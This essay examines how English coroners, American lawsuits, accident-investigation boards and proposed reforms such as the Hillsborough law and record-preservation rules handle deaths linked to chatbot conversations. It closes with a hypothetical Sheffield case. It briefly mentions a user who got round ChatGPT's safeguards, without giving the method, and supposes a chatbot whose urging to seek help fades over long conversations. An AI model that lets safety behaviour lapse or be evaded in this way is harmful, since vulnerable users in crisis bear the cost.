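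The system has drawbacks. RAND, an American research institute, warned in 1999 that companies expecting to be sued had a conflict of interest when they helped investigate their own accidents. Families and their lawyers cannot be parties, whereas at an inquest they can question the company's witness. The Board cannot enforce its recommendations either. The transport secretary must reply within 90 days, but a manufacturer need not reply, so in that respect a coroner in England has slightly more power.

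Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016. Britain has come closest to putting the idea into practice, in transport. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving cars without assigning blame. The government has planned to have the Act's wider scheme running in the second half of 2027.

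The United States tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022, could not compel evidence and relied on companies to cooperate. It still reported in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email, and called the company's security culture inadequate. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the Board's members while they were investigating another Chinese operation, against telephone companies. The Board showed that outside experts could criticise a powerful technology company effectively, but also that a government could easily remove them, so an AI board would need to be established by law.

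Other objections concern AI itself. A plane crash is obvious, but a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot may look like any other until someone reads the log. There could be far too many cases for one agency. Aircraft have agreed standards and flight recorders, whereas AI companies decide for themselves what to log. A board might also be as slow as a public inquiry.

Most of these problems would limit a board but not make it pointless. It could choose a few cases that seemed to show a wider fault, as the NTSB does with road crashes, and publish the basic facts early. It would be most useful for self-driving cars and AI agents, which can leave a detailed record of their actions. It would depend on coroners and families to notice deaths linked to conversations with AI.

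### Do lawsuits make inquests unnecessary?

One argument against a long inquest into a chatbot's role in a death is that a lawsuit will investigate it better. On this view, American lawyers can get more evidence than a coroner, the evidence will come out in court, a jury will decide what the chatbot did, and any family that wants answers can sue.

Lawyers with access to OpenAI's emails and sworn testimony from its managers will usually learn more about its decisions than a coroner in Hampshire who writes to the company in San Francisco, unless a judge dismisses or pauses the case early. Even a successful request to coordinate the California cases left the families unable to bring discovery motions for months, during which an average inquest would have been nearing its end.

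It is less certain that the evidence will become public. James Steyer of Common Sense Media said "devastating evidence" was emerging in the Meta trial when the company settled, which suggests that a trial can reveal a lot and that a company might want to stop one for that reason. The Tumbler Ridge ruling shows that judges sometimes refuse to keep chat logs secret. But if a case settles during discovery, the public may never see what the lawyers read.

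A jury may not answer the family's question either, because its verdict can depend on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether the company owed anyone a duty.

A family does not need to be rich to sue, because American lawyers often work for a share of the compensation, and foreign families have sued in California too. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports a case by a Canadian mother. But a family first has to know that there was a conversation with a chatbot, so the claim that any family can sue is the weakest part of the argument. After 15-year-old Mathias Habib died in Lebanon in April 2026, the security forces examined his devices and, according to Focal News, his family went three months without information. In Luca Cella Walker's case, a detective told the inquest about the conversation. An inquest follows such a death in England whether or not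 the parents suspect a chatbot, can find a lawyer or want to sue.

In practice, the argument mainly concerns how far an inquest should go. A coroner could reasonably leave the history of OpenAI's safety testing to the California courts, but would still need to establish how a child in Winchester died.

### When the cases overlap

A family normally has three years to bring a claim over a death in England and two in California. An inquest as slow as Molly Russell's would finish after either deadline, so a family may have to sue while the coroner is still collecting evidence.

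An English inquest may have to stop for a criminal case but not for a civil one, though the coroner may choose to wait. A company might ask for that to avoid answering the same questions twice. American judges do not always agree to pause a lawsuit for cases in other courts. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a lawsuit about a man who killed his mother and then himself, because related cases in state court would not resolve all the claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). A coroner could refuse a company for a similar reason, since lawsuits are not designed to settle how someone died.

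The greater difficulty is that lawsuits make witnesses careful. In England, a witness at an inquest may refuse to answer a question if the answer could incriminate them, but not because it might help someone sue their employer. A company's lawyers know that a family could quote the testimony in a California court, so they have a strong reason to send someone who knows little about the decision. Original documents are more useful to the coroner because they date from before anyone was thinking about the lawsuit.

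A lawsuit can supply some of those documents through the court's public file, as it may at Tumbler Ridge. For confidential material, the coroner or the family would have to ask the American judge to relax the secrecy order. In 2003, the federal appeals court that covers California said it strongly favoured giving people in related lawsuits access to such evidence, to avoid repeating the work of gathering it. That reasoning would help the coroner or the family, although an inquest is not a lawsuit and the 33 coordinated cases are in a state court that does not have to follow the decision. English civil courts have a similar restriction, which a judge can lift.

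Coroners can find it harder to get evidence from permanent accident investigators than from companies. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch protects cockpit recordings so that pilots will speak freely. In 2016 the High Court ruled that the senior coroner for Norfolk could not make the Branch hand over the recording from a helicopter crash that had killed four people. It added that coroners should not repeat the Branch's work without credible evidence that its investigation was incomplete, flawed or deficient. If Parliament created a body to investigate AI accidents and gave its evidence the same protection, coroners would gain an expert account of what the system did, but they might lose the right to check that account against the chat log.

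## Changes proposed for inquests and inquiries

When someone dies after conversations with a chatbot, the coroner may find that the chat log no longer exists, that the company is beyond the coroner's powers, or that nobody in court can explain the technical evidence. Campaigners, judges and peers have proposed changes that would ease most of these problems. They usually aimed these changes at social media companies or public bodies, so several would need to be broadened to help with AI.

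### Keeping adults' records

Baroness Kidron and the parents who campaigned for Jools' Law wanted companies to keep a child's records automatically after the child dies, but they did not ask for the same when an adult dies. Sir Adrian Fulford's proposals after the Southport attack would apply to some adults, but only those who have killed someone.

Kidron's main argument applies to deaths at any age. According to Parallel Parliament, she told the Lords in March 2026 that coroners underestimate how quickly they must act to preserve online records. She thought professionals of every kind struggled to grasp how much material is online and how easily it vanishes, so she did not blame coroners.

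The objection is that companies would have to keep a great deal of private material for no purpose. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, rejected Kidron's wording because it would have preserved records even when a child's online activity had nothing to do with the death. She said this would retain too much of other people's data and could breach Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The numbers would be much larger for adults. About 6,000 people a year take their own lives in England and Wales. If each death led to notices to three companies, Ofcom would send 18,000 a year, whereas coroners were making about 180 preservation requests a year up to May 2026.

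Most of those notices would be routine. A rule limited to suspected suicides and unexplained deaths would also avoid much of Levitt's objection, because a person's private conversations are often relevant to those deaths.

Kidron also objected to the six-month limit on preservation, because 45 per cent of inquests take longer than that and 18 per cent take more than a year. Levitt replied that six months is usually enough for a coroner to decide whether the records matter, and that the coroner can then choose to extend the period. That answer is reasonable if busy coroners' offices remember to extend the period before it ends.

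Kidron also proposed an amendment that would have made online harm a primary line of police enquiry after a child's death, with officers examining devices as soon as possible. Lord Clement-Jones said in support that police who found a child harmed in a park would not wait for a consultation before checking the CCTV. The government preferred guidance, which the National Police Chiefs' Council is writing, because guidance is easier to update than a statute. For chatbots, searching devices early may matter more than any notice, since a coroner cannot question a provider if nobody knows the person used it.

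### Answers from companies abroad

Kidron said that the whole system depends on resolving its conflict with the US Stored Communications Act. That week, a minister had written to her that interpretation of the American law "is not settled" and that the government, Ofcom and the companies were looking for "a path forward". She complained that an earlier government had called this a priority nearly two years before, and that the minister had not mentioned any talks with American ministers in the letter.

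Parliament could require every company that offers a chatbot in the UK to answer coroners' requests for information, whatever the age of the person who died, and let Ofcom fine those that refuse. This would end the argument over which chatbots section 101 covers. But a company that believed American law forbade disclosure would still face a conflict between the two countries' laws.

A lasting solution probably has to come from the United States. Congress could add coroners' requests to the exceptions in the Stored Communications Act, or the two governments could widen their agreement on evidence of serious crime to cover inquests. The danger is that other governments would demand the same access, and some might use a death as a pretext to read the conversations of a dissident's friends. The United States could reduce that risk by granting access only to countries with which it has an agreement,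 and by limiting that access to the accounts of people who have died.

Providers could also ask users whether a coroner or a named relative may read their conversations after their death, since the American law allows disclosure with consent. Google and Apple already let people choose someone to receive some of their data. In October 2026 the European Law Institute, which drafts model laws, published rules on succession and access to "digital remains", as Norris (2026) reported in *European Law Institute*. Consent best respects the dead person's wishes, but many people will never fill in a form, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to do so.

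### Expert help and a national record

The chair of a statutory inquiry can already sit with assessors, but coroners normally have to find and pay for an expert witness in each case. A shared panel of engineers and psychiatrists would save coroners from having to find new experts for each case.

An assessor's advice is not evidence, however, so a family or company may have no chance to challenge it. Many of the people who know commercial models best have also worked for the companies that make them. Panel members could declare their interests and give their advice in writing to everyone taking part. An adviser can help a coroner decide what to request, but I would still have anyone who gives an opinion on whether a model's reply contributed to a death do so as a witness.

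There is also no official count of inquests that have heard evidence about a chatbot. The yearly returns that coroners already send to the Ministry of Justice could include a question about this. Georgia Richards's Preventable Deaths Tracker shows how much one researcher can do with published reports, but it cannot include deaths that never led to one.

A count of AI-involved deaths would mislead people if it included everyone who had used a chatbot, such as someone who asked for a recipe on the day they died. The record should therefore separate cases in which the coroner merely heard about a chatbot from those in which the coroner found that it had contributed to the death. Even then, the count would leave out people whom a chatbot had helped to stay alive, so it could not show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

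### One inquiry into many deaths

The families who want a single public inquiry into deaths linked to online purchases argue that separate coroners' reports have failed. That argument would also apply if several inquests found the same fault in one chatbot.

Coroners can link inquests, but the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe this as a way to handle deaths from the same event. Deaths that followed conversations with the same AI model, on different nights in different towns, would hardly qualify. An inquiry could compare the logs, demand the company's test results and ask why nobody had noticed the pattern.

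A chatbot inquiry might take years, and the conversations it examined might have little in common. Parallel Parliament's *Hillsborough Law Debate* (2025) records Levitt saying that the Cabinet Office was looking for ways to make inquiries report faster, though the work was at an early stage. To limit these problems, a chatbot inquiry could examine perhaps ten deaths in detail, publish its findings about the fault first, and leave the individual inquests to continue.

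### The Hillsborough law

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, or Hillsborough law, is the most advanced of these reforms. Andy Burnham, now prime minister, introduced an earlier version as a backbench MP, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2017 election. In 2024 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights unanimously called for such a law. The Commons passed the present bill unanimously in July 2026, after a delay over whether it would cover the intelligence services. It now does. Lawless reported then that the Lords were expected to approve the bill within weeks. They held their second reading debate on 1 September (Alton, 2026), but by late November the bill had not become law.

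Its central rule is a duty of candour. A public authority must tell a coroner or inquiry, without waiting to be asked, if it has relevant information or if its own conduct may be relevant. Once it receives a written direction, it must also:

- provide the information and point out what is especially significant;
- correct errors and omissions in what it has provided;
- state its position on the matters under investigation, unless excused.

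The head of the organisation would have to take reasonable steps to see that this happens. Anyone who deliberately obstructs an investigation by breaking the duty could go to prison for up to two years. The duty would apply to inquests already under way when the bill becomes law.

A private company that performs a public function comes under the duty, but only for that function. Otherwise, the duty applies only if the company had a health and safety responsibility towards the public or its workers in connection with the incident, or if it supplied a service under a direct contract with a public authority and the service had a significant impact on the public. The government's notes give the example of a firm whose defective software causes something like the Horizon scandal.

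A company that sold the NHS a chatbot for patients might therefore be covered, although a coroner would have to consider whether a single death counted as a significant impact on the public. A company that offers a chatbot directly to consumers would normally not be covered. A lawyer could argue that such a company is responsible for its users under general health and safety law, because employers owe duties to people outside their workforce, but a court might well disagree.

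Rennard, in *Hillsborough Law Bill*, criticises the omission of subcontractors. This could be a serious gap for AI, because a firm with an NHS contract may run its chatbot on another developer's model. Only the firm would have to be candid, even though the developer holds the safety test results.

The bill would also have little force in California. Prosecutors could charge a person or company outside the UK only if they were a UK national, lived in the UK or were incorporated there. They could charge a British subsidiary, but its parent company may hold the records, as Google argued in Leo Barber's case.

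Parliament could extend the duty to any company that is an interested person. A company facing lawsuits would object to volunteering evidence against itself, but the bill already expects this of public contractors and leaves legal privilege intact. Even without an extension, the bill could help in chatbot cases because it binds the police, schools and hospitals. For example, a police force that had seen a chatbot on someone's phone would have to tell the coroner.

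### Lawyers for families

The bill would give bereaved families free legal representation, whatever their income, at inquests in England and Wales where a public authority is an interested person. The authority would pay. The funding would cover one family member, and others only in exceptional cases.

Levitt acknowledged the fear that inquests would become a "battle of the lawyers" that enriched lawyers and took longer. To address this, the bill allows public authorities to hire lawyers only where necessary and proportionate. A coroner may also report bad conduct by the authorities or their lawyers, and whoever receives the report must reply.

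None of this applies if an AI company is the only organisation involved. The family would have to ask for exceptional funding, which Molly Russell's family got only after an appeal, while the company could hire as many lawyers as it liked. If an NHS trust were also an interested person, the family would automatically get a lawyer, who could also question the AI company.

The obvious remedy is to fund the family in both cases and make the company pay. But a company might then refuse to take part to avoid the bill, so it should have to pay whenever its conduct is in question, whether or not it takes part. Collecting the money from a company in California could still be difficult, and taxpayers might end up covering the cost.

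### Checking what happened afterwards

INQUEST, a charity that supports bereaved families, has campaigned for a "national oversight mechanism", a body that would collect and follow up recommendations from inquests and inquiries. Alton, Rennard and Baroness Sanderson raised the idea in the Lords in November 2025. Levitt agreed that mistakes are too often repeated, pointed to the government's online record of its responses to inquiries, and said ministers were considering how to improve scrutiny.

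One objection to a powerful follow-up body is that coroners' reports vary in quality, so it might press organisations to carry out bad ideas. But the body could ask recipients, such as Pinterest after Molly Russell's inquest, whether they had done what they promised, without judging the ideas. If a chatbot provider promised a better filter, the body could ask for the test results.

### What the reforms would cost

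British data protection law covers only living people, so the dead have little legal protection against others reading their chatbot conversations. The law does protect living people mentioned in those conversations, but they may never learn that a log exists. The person who died may have written about a sister's abortion or a colleague's debts. They may also have described violence by a husband, who has a right to take part in the inquest as a close relative and will expect to see the relevant documents.

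A coroner can remove irrelevant passages and disclose the rest in stages. That protects people after a death, but it does not reassure someone deciding whether to confide in a chatbot, because they cannot know what a coroner would think relevant. Some people may stop confiding in chatbots, including some who may have nobody else to talk to. This risk is the best argument for preserving records widely but reading them only when there is a specific reason.

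Publicity can also be dangerous. Suicides tend to rise after heavy coverage of a celebrity's suicide, especially when reports describe the method. An ordinary inquest attracts much less attention, but one about a famous chatbot may attract more than usual. Newspapers reported how Luca had got round ChatGPT's safeguards, and another user could try the same thing. Coroners must normally sit in public, but they do not have to read every message aloud. They could also tell the company about a weakness early enough for it to be fixed before the hearing.

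Companies may respond to these changes by keeping fewer records. A preservation notice cannot recover a conversation that a provider never stored, and a provider worried about inquests could shorten its retention period or record fewer of its staff's decisions. Regulators could require providers to keep conversations that their filters had flagged, but those are among the most sensitive they hold and would attract hackers. Companies also have their own reasons to keep records. OpenAI, for example, relied on Adam Raine's full chat history in its defence.

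The reforms would also add to coroners' work. If someone exchanged 100 messages a night with a chatbot for two months, there would be about 6,000 messages, and reading them once at ten seconds each would take nearly 17 hours. A language model could find the important passages much faster, but the coroner would need to read those in context, and should probably not use the model under investigation to find them. Without more money, improving the evidence in these cases would make other families wait longer for inquests.

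### One death under both sets of rules

Suppose Daniel, a 24-year-old warehouse worker in Sheffield, has been talking to a chatbot for five months. Its provider is in California and erases a conversation 30 days after the user deletes it. On the night of Monday 11 January 2027 Daniel has a long conversation and deletes it. He takes his own life the next day. He had not been under the care of any public body.

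Under present law, the coroner opens an investigation on 12 January. The police cannot unlock Daniel's phone, and they do not suspect a crime that would let them ask the American authorities for his records. On 10 February the provider erases his last conversation. On 1 March his sister, sorting out his bank account, finds monthly payments to the provider.

The coroner writes to the provider on 3 March. Three weeks later the provider agrees to keep the older conversations but refuses to hand them over, citing American law. The coroner serves a Schedule 5 notice on 14 April and gets the same answer. Ofcom cannot help because Daniel was an adult. His sister could apply to a court in San Francisco, but she cannot afford a lawyer there and might lose.

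The hearing on 20 September lasts a morning. The coroner concludes that Daniel died by suicide and can say only that he had used a chatbot. On 4 October the coroner sends the provider and the government a prevention of future deaths report about the missing records, for the same reasons as Gritt. Their replies are due by 29 November.

With the reforms, the case could go like this:

| Date | What changes | What could still go wrong |
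|---|---|---|
| 19 January | The coroner notifies Ofcom, which sends preservation notices to the main chatbot providers | Daniel may have used a false name or an unknown email address |
| 2 February | The provider confirms that it has his account and has kept the deleted conversation | It would have nothing to keep if he had used a service that stores no conversations |
| 1 March | An expert helps the coroner request the log, model version and filter alerts | American law may still block the log unless Congress or a new agreement allows it |
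| 10 May | The log arrives, and a funded lawyer reads it for his sister | The Hillsborough law as drafted would not pay, because no public authority is involved |
| 15 November | A company witness answers questions at a two-day hearing | The witness may know little about the decisions that matter |
| 29 November | The coroner's report goes to the provider, and the death enters the national record | The provider may still decline to change anything |

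The hearing is eight weeks later than it would be under present law, and costs more. Suppose the log shows that on four earlier nights the chatbot had urged Daniel to ring his sister, but did not do so on the last. A psychiatrist thinks the final conversation may have deepened his despair, but cannot say that it probably did. The coroner therefore does not find that the chatbot contributed to his death. His sister learns what he wrote that night, including some things about her that he had never told her.

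The coroner can still report the risk that the chatbot's encouragement to seek help fades in long conversations. The provider must reply by 24 January 2028, and says it has replaced the model. The follow-up body asks for tests of the new model. The national record shows that four other inquests have heard evidence about the old model. This gives ministers a reason to consider an inquiry, though they could decide against it.
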